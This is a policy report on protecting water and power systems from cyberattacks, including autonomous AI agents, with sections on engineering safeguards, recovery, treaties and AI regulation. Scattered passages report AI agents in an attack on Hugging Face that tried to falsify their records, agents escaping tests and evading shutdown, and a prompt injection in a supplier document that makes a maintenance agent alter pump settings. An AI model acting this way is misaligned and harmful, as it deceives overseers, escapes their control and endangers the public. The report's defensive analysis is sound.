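A physical limit works even if nobody notices the attack. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* gives the example of a pipe that adds lye to drinking water. If the pipe is too narrow to carry more than twice the normal amount, an attacker who orders 100 times the normal amount will get only twice as much. Engineers would have to make sure a double dose is safe, and the pipe would also stop staff from adding more when they had a good reason to.

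Many machines already have protection that works whatever the controller is doing, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Slides from the American Public Works Association suggest fitting a pressure switch after each water pump and wiring it to the pump's controller, to keep the water main from bursting. This helps against an attack only if the switch is wired to stop the pump directly, because an intruder could alter the controller's program to ignore the switch.

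Such devices also protect against ordinary faults. WaterISAC's *’15CFAM’ is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)* notes that a broken component can cause a chemical overdose just as an attack can. An owner who doubts that hackers will attack may therefore still find the device worth buying.

Simple devices cannot replace every safety instrumented system. The safe temperature in a chemical reactor may depend on its pressure and contents, and calculating it usually takes a programmable controller. Owners can keep such a controller off other networks and lock it against reprogramming. The Triton attackers got into their target's controllers partly because staff had left the key switches in the position that allows reprogramming.

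### Beginning with the event that must never happen

No owner can afford a physical limit on everything. Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the 2007 Aurora test, developed a method for choosing what to protect, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. Engineers therefore begin with the event that must never happen and work backwards to remove the digital path to it. Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* names the four phases:

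1. **Consequence prioritisation:** decide which events would do the most harm, before asking how likely they are.
2. **System-of-systems analysis:** trace the equipment, software, people and suppliers that could affect each event.
3. **Consequence-based targeting:** work out how an attacker could use them to cause it.
4. **Mitigations and protections:** remove that route, or make it harmless.

The laboratory's trainers use a water pump to teach a broader set of design principles, but their example also fits these phases well and applies to the pump that fills the town's tank. The fictional utility in Wright and Lampe's workbook can accept an outage of less than a day, but not damage to equipment it needs. An overflowing tank is therefore a nuisance, while a wrecked pump is what the utility must prevent. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright,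 2024) describes a hypothetical attacker who breaks the pumps by rapidly switching them on and off, causing an 18-month outage.

In the second phase, engineers list everything that can start the pump, including the PLC and an operator at the screen. The fictional utility is also moving its controls to a cloud service, which adds the cloud company and the software supplier to the list. In the third phase, they find that an attacker could use any of these, but every route ends at the wire carrying the PLC's on/off signal to the motor.

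They can protect that wire with what Wright (2024), in *CIE Basic Presentation*, identifies as a mechanical time-delay relay. The relay makes the motor wait before it can start again. This matters because a motor draws several times its normal current when it starts, and repeated starts can overheat it. An attacker who switched the pump on for five seconds and off for five could otherwise start it 360 times an hour. With a ten-minute delay, the limit is six. (These timings are illustrative, and the right delay depends on the motor.)

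The relay has no network connection, so the attacker cannot change the delay remotely. Staff can see the relay and test it by sending the pump two start commands in quick succession. It also leaves the existing protections in place. The trainers look for all of these qualities in a control.

A simpler design can remove other routes for an attack. In the trainers' example, the utility considered a variable-speed drive that takes commands over the network, but it chose a plain relay that can only turn the pump on or off. The drive would have saved energy at low flow and started the motor more gently, but it would also have given an intruder more to tamper with.

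The attacker can still keep the pump switched off. If the town's tank contains three metres of water and the level falls by 25 centimetres an hour, staff have 12 hours to reach the pump and run it by hand. Lampe and Wright expect very little loss. They would expect more trouble if the utility later connected its chlorine dosing to the cloud, because staff might not notice an empty chlorine tank. The engineers would then have to start again with a new worst event.

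There is little evidence that the whole method works. R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* repeats a claim that pilot studies at a large electric utility and a national security site were "transformationally effective", but gives no numbers. A feature from Idaho National Laboratory quotes one expert who considers 80 percent of the necessary changes relatively straightforward for water utilities. The same feature reports that 45 percent of those who answered a letter about the method said they would include it in funding proposals. Neither figure measures whether the method stops attacks.

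The better argument for the method is that engineers can test many of its protections directly. Its main weakness is that these protections cover only events somebody has thought of. They also work best on individual machines and cannot prevent every cascading blackout, so grid operators also need ways to recover.

### Getting services back

Manual operation has ended several attacks quickly, including the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, but it takes many people. If ten pumping stations each need one person around the clock, the utility has to fill 30 eight-hour shifts a day, which takes 42 people working five shifts a week. Lampe and Wright's plan includes a contract for enough staff to last two weeks, after which the utility would need emergency workers. In a regional attack, many utilities might call the same contractor.

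Manual skills also fade when staff rarely use them. In its slides, APWA urges utilities to recover the "lost art" of manual operation by writing down the procedures and resources they would need. Regular drills with the computers switched off would show whether the written procedures work.

Restarting a dead grid by hand is much harder than running a pump by hand. Operators can prepare by testing the power stations that can start without outside electricity, keeping radios that do not depend on the telephone network, and storing clean copies of controller programs offline. In November 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a restart exercise on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Utility crews had to restore power to a small isolated grid while a team acting as attackers interfered. Such exercises can expose faulty tools and plans, but they cannot show how long a restart would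 take in a region of 50 million people.

Manual work and restart plans cannot replace a destroyed transformer. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and makers often build them to order. By 2024, American buyers commonly waited two to four years for a new one. Utilities can restore service much faster if a spare is available. In a 2012 exercise, the Department of Homeland Security and its industry partners moved a set of specially designed transformers by road from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in under a week.

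That exercise involved one site, in peacetime, with units designed for easy transport. Power companies share some spares, but a pool that covers ordinary failures could run out if an attacker destroyed several transformers of the same type. No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large grid transformer. Spares would also be useful after storms or physical attacks, and may matter more there, which strengthens the argument for buying them.

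Someone would also have to decide which sites get crews, fuel and spares first. CSIS notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, coordinates the national response to a major cyberattack but has no clear authority to direct other government bodies. CSIS proposes an operations centre where officials can meet in person, since their networks may be down. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, according to Mother Jones. Mullin told the House committee that the agency can still do its job because of new technology, but did not say what the technology was.

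### Why owners do not do more

Most of these measures are old ideas. Robert Lee of Dragos, whom Adevărul quotes, thinks defenders could win but will not.

Money is a large part of the problem. A $200,000 security project costs 67 cents per customer for a utility with 300,000 customers, but $100 for one with 2,000. Small utilities also have few staff, and the person who repairs the pumps may also look after the computers. In 2024 the EPA said that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had recently inspected violated basic requirements of the federal law on risk assessments and emergency plans, and some still used default passwords.

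Private power companies in the United States generally need approval from state regulators before they can recover costs through customers' bills. The companies usually earn a profit on equipment they buy, but not on wages or training, so they have more reason to buy a new monitoring system than to pay for regular manual drills. Regulators have to judge whether customers should pay for protection against an attack that may never happen. Because customers and other businesses bear most of the losses from a long blackout, a power company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on protection.

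Old equipment raises the cost further. Geller (2026) warns in *‘What the hell is going on?’* that businesses will struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. A plant may have to stop production to replace a controller that still works. Until then, a firewall or time-delay relay in front of the old controller may be the best protection the plant can afford.

### Defences aimed at autonomous attackers

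A time-delay relay works equally well against a person, a worm and an AI agent. Dubber and Lazar call for this kind of non-digital backup and for research into ways to disrupt hostile agents. Several proposals target AI agents specifically, but researchers regard them as unproven starting points.

Decoys are the defense closest to ordinary practice. Defenders set up fake machines that no employee has any reason to use, so any attempt to log in is suspicious. Decoys work well against agents that try one machine after another. If a network has 30 real machines and three decoys, an agent that tries ten of the 33 at random has about a 68 percent chance of touching at least one decoy. Decoys have caught many human intruders and simple worms, but there is little public evidence on how well they work against capable agents. An agent that could tell decoys from real machines would be less likely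 to touch one. An alarm also helps only if a person or other software responds in time.

Cloud companies could limit an agent's access to computing power by verifying who rents large numbers of AI chips and cutting off customers whose activity looks like an attack. This could stop an agent that needs to rent a lot of computing power in its own name. It would do much less against an agent that steals access from a legitimate customer, or against a worm like Guan and colleagues', which ran on a single captured GPU. Nobody has publicly tested these controls against an agent trying to sustain itself.

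Whoever deploys an agent could also build in a way to stop it. One option is an expiry date, which needs no contact with the operators. Each new copy would have to keep the original date, because if every copy got its own seven days, the population could last indefinitely. Another option is for the agent to stop unless it regularly receives permission with its operators' digital signature. Outsiders could not forge that permission, but they could block it, and a military operator might not accept a weapon that the enemy can switch off by cutting a cable.

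These mechanisms work in ordinary software, where the program cannot change its own rules. They have not been tested in an agent that can rewrite its code, or whose model runs without the surrounding software. In July 2026, OpenAI had trouble finding every running version of its own models, which suggests that even a cooperative shutdown can miss some. The targets of an attack cannot install these mechanisms, so this protection depends on the people who build and release the agent.

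## Laws, treaties and company rules

The people who build and release an autonomous cyberweapon can limit it better than anyone else, but hardly any law requires them to give it an expiry date or an off switch. International rules on cyberattacks mostly cover what states do on purpose, so they apply poorly when software attacks a waterworks on its own. Rules for infrastructure owners and AI developers apply better in this case. For example, a utility has to secure its controllers whether the attacker is a soldier, a criminal or a runaway program.

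| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Enforcement | Does it cover an attack nobody ordered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms of 2015 | All states, voluntarily | No intentional damage to critical infrastructure | Blame and sanctions from other states | No, unless a state knowingly lets it continue |
| Law of armed conflict | States and armed groups at war | Attack only military targets and limit civilian harm | Courts, rarely | Partly, because it bans weapons whose effects nobody can limit |
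| NERC standards | Large power companies in the US and much of Canada | Protect the computers that run the main grid | Fines | Yes |
| NIS2 | Medium and large EU organisations in essential sectors | Manage cyber risks and report incidents | Fines | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products sold in the EU | Secure design and updates | Fines and product bans | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Publish safety rules and report serious incidents | Fines | Yes, except lawful federal activity |
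| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Test the most capable models and report incidents | Fines | Yes, except purely military systems |
| Company thresholds | The company itself | Add safeguards when a model reaches a set ability | Mostly the company | Yes, if its tests reveal the danger |

### What states have promised each other

In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that break international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure. The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms on 23 December 2015, the day hackers cut power to part of western Ukraine.

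Because that norm covers only intentional damage, a state would not break it if its agent got into a power station by accident. Under a broader norm, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for cyber operations that wrong another state, so a government that learns of a runaway agent in its data centres should act. But this norm applies only once the government knows about the agent, and even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

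CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that this second norm restates binding law and that nobody has ever applied it. However, some governments, including the American one, have not accepted that the duty is binding in cyberspace. The commentary's main example of the failure to apply the norm is the scam compounds of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which operate at known locations and have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. A state might act faster against a runaway agent than against a scam compound, because local officials would probably not be taking bribes to protect the agent.

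The UN discussed these norms in a series of temporary groups, the last of which sat from 2021 to 2025. Their successor, the Global Mechanism, is meant to be permanent, according to *Всемирный механизм в действии*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It held its first substantive session in July 2026. Russia and some other countries want new rules to be legally binding, while the United States and most Western countries want them to stay voluntary.

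The Global Mechanism can't punish anyone, and it works with little outside expertise. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that governments blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. Russia alone objected to 43. Any one state can block an organisation without giving a reason.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, prepares its *GM summaries* with AI tools and then checks them. The summaries record that delegations described AI as a way to automate and speed up attacks, and asked the forum not to duplicate UN talks on AI elsewhere. That could leave a gap on autonomous cyberweapons, since the UN's main talks on autonomous weapons have been about physical ones.

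The delegations also discussed a more immediately useful measure, a directory of officials whom governments can contact in a cyber emergency. In an attack nobody ordered, the victim and the state whose software had escaped would both want to stop it, and they could at least use the directory to find out whom to call.

### How the laws of war apply to code

In an armed conflict, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in *Global Mechanism on ICTs*, a July 2026 statement to the new UN forum, that these rules cover cyber operations, including those that use AI. The statement cites a 2024 resolution, adopted at a conference of all states, which says that the law protects civilians against such operations.

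Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, gives special protection to drinking water supplies, dams and nuclear power stations. Other power stations can be lawful targets if they serve the enemy's army. The protocol also bans attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A state that released something like NotPetya in wartime would probably break this rule, even though it had not chosen most of the victims. The same could apply to releasing an agent that its operators cannot predict or recall, because the release itself would be the unlawful act.

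States that have joined the protocol must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. An AI agent is harder to check than a bomb. Reviewers can measure a bomb's blast, but an agent's behaviour depends on the networks it enters and may change after an update, so one review before release is not enough. Each state chooses its own review method and can keep the results secret.

The United States has not joined the protocol, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. Its separate policy on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve some of them, but both the 2012 version and the 2023 update exempted cyber capabilities.

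International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so it would not cover a blackout that an escaped agent caused in peacetime. Governments also disagree about how far it protects data and computers from damage that is not physical. The ICRC asks them to consider whether "increasingly autonomous" cyber capabilities need additional limits. Enforcement is weak because most war crimes require proof that the accused acted knowingly.

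### Who answers when an agent exceeds its orders

An army might order a software agent to disable the radar at an enemy air base, and the agent might then shut down the grid that supplies the nearest city. Under the usual statement of the law, which a UN commission of lawyers completed in 2001, a state is responsible for its soldiers and officials even when they exceed their authority. Software is not an official, but a court could still hold the state responsible by treating the agent as equipment the army chose to use.

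The victim would still have to identify a rule that the state had broken. If the rule forbids only intentional damage, the state can reply that it intended to attack only the radar. The victim would also need evidence of where the agent came from. *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), concludes that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy, but that autonomy makes this responsibility much harder to prove and enforce.

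A state is harder to hold responsible when someone outside the government runs the agent. It is generally responsible for what a contractor or proxy does only if that group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If the group's agent then chose a target that neither the state nor the group had discussed, the state could say it had never directed that attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect contractors to be among the first to use offensive agents, as the United States involves private companies more deeply in its cyber operations.

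If the agent escapes from a private company's test, no state has carried out the attack. The company's home government may have a duty to stop the attack once it learns of it, but the damage could already be done by then.

Some researchers suggest that states consider strict liability for high-risk operations, which would require them to pay for any damage regardless of intent or care. A 1972 treaty already makes states strictly liable for damage their satellites cause on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. Strict liability would be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because the victim may not know whose agent caused the damage, whereas Canada knew whose satellite had fallen.

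### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes these weapons as able to select and attack targets without human intervention once activated.

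A review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep working for two more years. A group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding treaty. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument.

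The talks ended without binding rules despite wide support because the convention works by consensus, which lets any of its 128 parties block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia resisted binding rules for autonomous weapons in the same year that it demanded them for cyberspace. Its position seems to depend on what each set of rules would restrict.

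InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the talks, says some observers and former officers think states should be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines (1997) and cluster bombs (2008) did this and quickly got strong treaties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either one. In 2025, five European countries bordering Russia or its ally Belarus decided to leave the landmine treaty.

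Even a binding agreement might not cover cyberweapons. The talks concern lethal weapons that use sensors to find their targets, but software that shuts down a water plant kills nobody directly and may not use sensors of its own. States could extend the definition to cover such software, but that would give countries that oppose binding rules another reason to object.

### The case against relying on a ban

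Dubber and Lazar argue that a ban on military AI cyber agents would not work, because cyberweapons are cheap, easy to deny and especially useful to weaker states. Code also spreads more easily than uranium, so a ban would have little effect on the criminals and rogue states most willing to take risks. They add that a ban might make defenders complacent.

One proposal is to slow the spread of autonomous cyber agents. Under this proposal, states should not hand agents to proxies or leak tools that others could build into one. Researchers should weigh the risks before publishing models or training code that could help build one, and might share some work only with trusted partners.

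Much of their case against a ban also applies to these proposals, because nobody can check whether a state has secretly given an agent to a proxy. But a state has a selfish reason not to, since the agent could spread back and damage its own economy. The advice to researchers is easier to follow for new work than for old. The worm that Guan and colleagues built, for example, ran on a model that anyone could already download.

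The complacency argument is weaker, because Dubber and Lazar offer no evidence for it and a utility that has to fit time-delay relays must do so with or without a treaty. A ban that criminals ignored could still discourage governments and give courts grounds to act against companies that built such weapons.

### The verification problem

Dubber and Lazar's strongest objection is that states could not check whether others were obeying a ban, because a state that shows inspectors an exploit can no longer use it. Inspectors who watch officials delete a program also cannot know whether a copy remains elsewhere.

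One option is to regulate what states do instead of what they own. Checking whether a state has kept a promise not to attack water supplies doesn't require inspecting its software, because an attack on a waterworks is hard to miss. Proving who was responsible remains a problem. This approach also works poorly against hidden access that disrupts nothing, such as the Chinese hackers' long presence in American infrastructure networks.

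States could instead monitor computing power. Training a leading AI model takes a large data centre, which is easier to find than a program. Monitoring might reveal who is developing the most capable agents, but not who is running a small open-weight model on a single captured GPU.

Governments could also demonstrate their safeguards. One government might let another watch a harmless version of its agent shut down on its expiry date. The observers would learn that a working shutdown mechanism existed, but not whether the real weapon contained it.

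States sometimes accept treaties they cannot verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers also has no inspections, but armies have largely kept to it, probably because they had little use for the weapon. Cyberweapons are more useful than blinding lasers, so a complete ban looks unlikely to hold. A narrower agreement on recall mechanisms and emergency contacts has a better chance of holding, because most states would want to keep control of their own weapons anyway.

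### Approval from the top and red lines

Some researchers propose that a president or minister approve any high-risk operation by an autonomous agent, after a written risk assessment, and that legislators be able to review it. President Obama set a similar rule in 2012, when he signed a secret directive requiring presidential approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump gave military commanders more freedom. A government can loosen such a rule as quickly as it made it, and outsiders may not find out.

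A leader's approval of an operation covers the plan but not the choices the agent makes afterwards. The same researchers therefore suggest that people monitor any agent meant to destroy physical equipment and be able to override it at once. This would rule out agents that wait inside an enemy's power stations for months without contact, because nobody could override them. Armed forces would probably resist the rule for that reason, but it would prevent the weapons most likely to keep operating after their orders expire.

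Csernatoni and Pawlak want the European Union to promote red lines against autonomous cyber operations that target civilian infrastructure, hospitals or nuclear command systems. States are most likely to accept the one on nuclear command systems, because no nuclear power wants an enemy to mistake a stray agent for preparation for a first strike.

A state can keep its autonomous agents away from nuclear systems only if it knows where those systems are. India and Pakistan solved a simpler version of this problem in a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, through several crises. Listing reactors reveals little because they are large and mostly well known, but an enemy with a list of nuclear command networks would know exactly what to attack. States could avoid making lists by keeping autonomous agents out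 of all military satellites and long-distance military communications, but they would have to give up many targets that have no nuclear role.

### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

Direct talks between the United States and China may achieve more than talks at the UN. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October 2026 the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence. A month earlier, the United States had announced that it would hold regular talks with China on advanced AI and set up a channel for AI incidents.

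In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun about a year before the deal, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. In 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

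An incident channel is the most realistic part of a new agreement, because it requires neither side to reveal or give up a weapon. If an American agent escaped into a Chinese power company's network, a quick admission could keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack, but only if the United States knew the agent was its own and was willing to say so. A promise to stay out of each other's civilian infrastructure would reduce the danger much more, but each government would lose a threat it may want in a war over Taiwan. Neither deal would bind Russia, Iran or criminals.

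### Duties on infrastructure owners

Power companies face some of the strictest cybersecurity rules in American infrastructure. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires owners of large power stations and transmission lines to control access to important computers, train staff and prepare recovery plans. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards generally don't cover local distribution networks, although the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 attacked companies that run such networks.

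American water utilities have no comparable federal rules. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers industries including energy, water, transport and health. Organisations must manage their cyber risks and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive mostly exempts small companies, which often have the weakest security. Many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for writing it into national law.

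Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required equipment makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, new products must be secure by default, and makers must normally supply security updates for at least five years. If these rules had applied earlier, they might have made attacks like the one on French supermarket freezers harder.

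Most of these requirements will not apply to old equipment unless its maker substantially changes it. Plants replace controllers so slowly that most of those in use at the end of 2030 would probably predate the rules. Five years of updates is also short for equipment that often runs for 10 to 15 years.

### Duties on AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to describing an attack that nobody ordered. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by an advanced AI model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The harm must come from a single incident and exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

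A blackout could meet the first condition well before the second. At the death rates in past blackouts, 50 people would die after roughly 1.4 to 8 million person-days without power, which a city of 3 million would reach in half a day to about three days. Its businesses might lose a lot of income in that time, but it isn't clear that lost income counts as property damage.

The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks and to follow what they have published. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

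The law defines an incident more narrowly than it defines risk. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of the agents tried to falsify their records, but it is debatable whether this meets that definition. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it does not cover most American military agents.

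The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

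People can be convicted for some computer damage they didn't intend. When the appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction for his 1988 worm, it ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission, not that he meant to harm them. This reasoning is harder to apply when an agent breaks in on its own, because prosecutors may find nobody who intended even the break-in.

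### Europe's governance gap

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that European law relies too much on making products safe before they go on sale. An AI agent can pass a test and then behave differently once it has new tools or reads something malicious.

A water company might give an AI agent access to its manuals, email and pump controls to help with maintenance. An attacker could then hide an instruction in a supplier's document. If the agent treated the instruction as part of its job, it would change the pump's settings, and to the network's defences this would look like a trusted program doing something it has permission to do. Microsoft had a milder failure in early 2026, when a bug let its Copilot assistant summarise confidential emails for weeks despite settings meant to stop it.

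Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore want continuous monitoring of agents, logs of their actions, firm limits on what they may access and a way to suspend them. They also want to know who has access to high-risk computing services, and a legal basis for cutting off attackers. The monitoring rules would help the water company, because it owns the agent and can switch it off, but they would not stop a hostile agent running on stolen computers abroad without a European regulator's licence.

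The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Csernatoni and Pawlak think this exclusion matters because the most dangerous agents may be among those systems. Removing it would be difficult, since EU governments guard their control over defence. They could more easily adopt the same safeguards in their own armed forces and require them in contracts.

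### Company thresholds and restricted release

AI developers also set rules for themselves. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. The second criterion comes close to describing an autonomous cyberweapon.

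On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. OpenAI began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

Anthropic had gone further in April, when it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing it first gave access to companies that maintain widely used software, and in June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries.

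Restricted release gives defenders time. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by several months. That may be long enough for a software company to find and fix many flaws, but a chemical plant that installs updates once a year could still be waiting for its next shutdown when attackers get a similar model.

These restrictions mainly stop outsiders from misusing a model. They would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running those agents itself, some of them with safeguards off. OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards during development once a model is rated Critical, and these matter more for an attack that nobody ordered.

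Governments can also press a company to change its rules. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that OpenAI won a military contract within hours. Neither of Anthropic's two limits expressly covers an autonomous attack on a power grid.

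### Where to set the threshold

Companies need to decide how much potential harm should trigger expensive safeguards. GovAI argues that a $100 billion attack on the American grid is a poor trigger. An AI model that let unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably already be more dangerous in other fields, so the company should have acted earlier. The most capable states may not need AI's help, and outside war they hold back mainly because they fear retaliation, so it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

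GovAI thinks a lower threshold of $10 billion may be more useful because attacks of that size look much easier, so a model could make a real difference to who can carry one out. A grid attack of that size would still kill about 400 to 2,500 people at the death rates in past blackouts.

More models would reach a lower threshold, and the safeguards would also affect legitimate users. For example, an AI model might refuse to help a water company test its own controllers. Developers could reduce this problem by matching the safeguards to the size of the danger. At $10 billion, they might verify users and monitor hacking requests, and reserve measures such as withholding a model for more serious abilities.

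The choice of dollar figure matters less for an agent that acts on its own. GovAI's argument is about which people a model would help to carry out attacks, and how willing they are to attack. The threat of retaliation does not deter software, and an agent that escapes from a test needs no outside user. For such agents, developers would do better to base the trigger on what a model can do without help, such as copying itself or breaking out of a test network, regardless of the likely damage in dollars.
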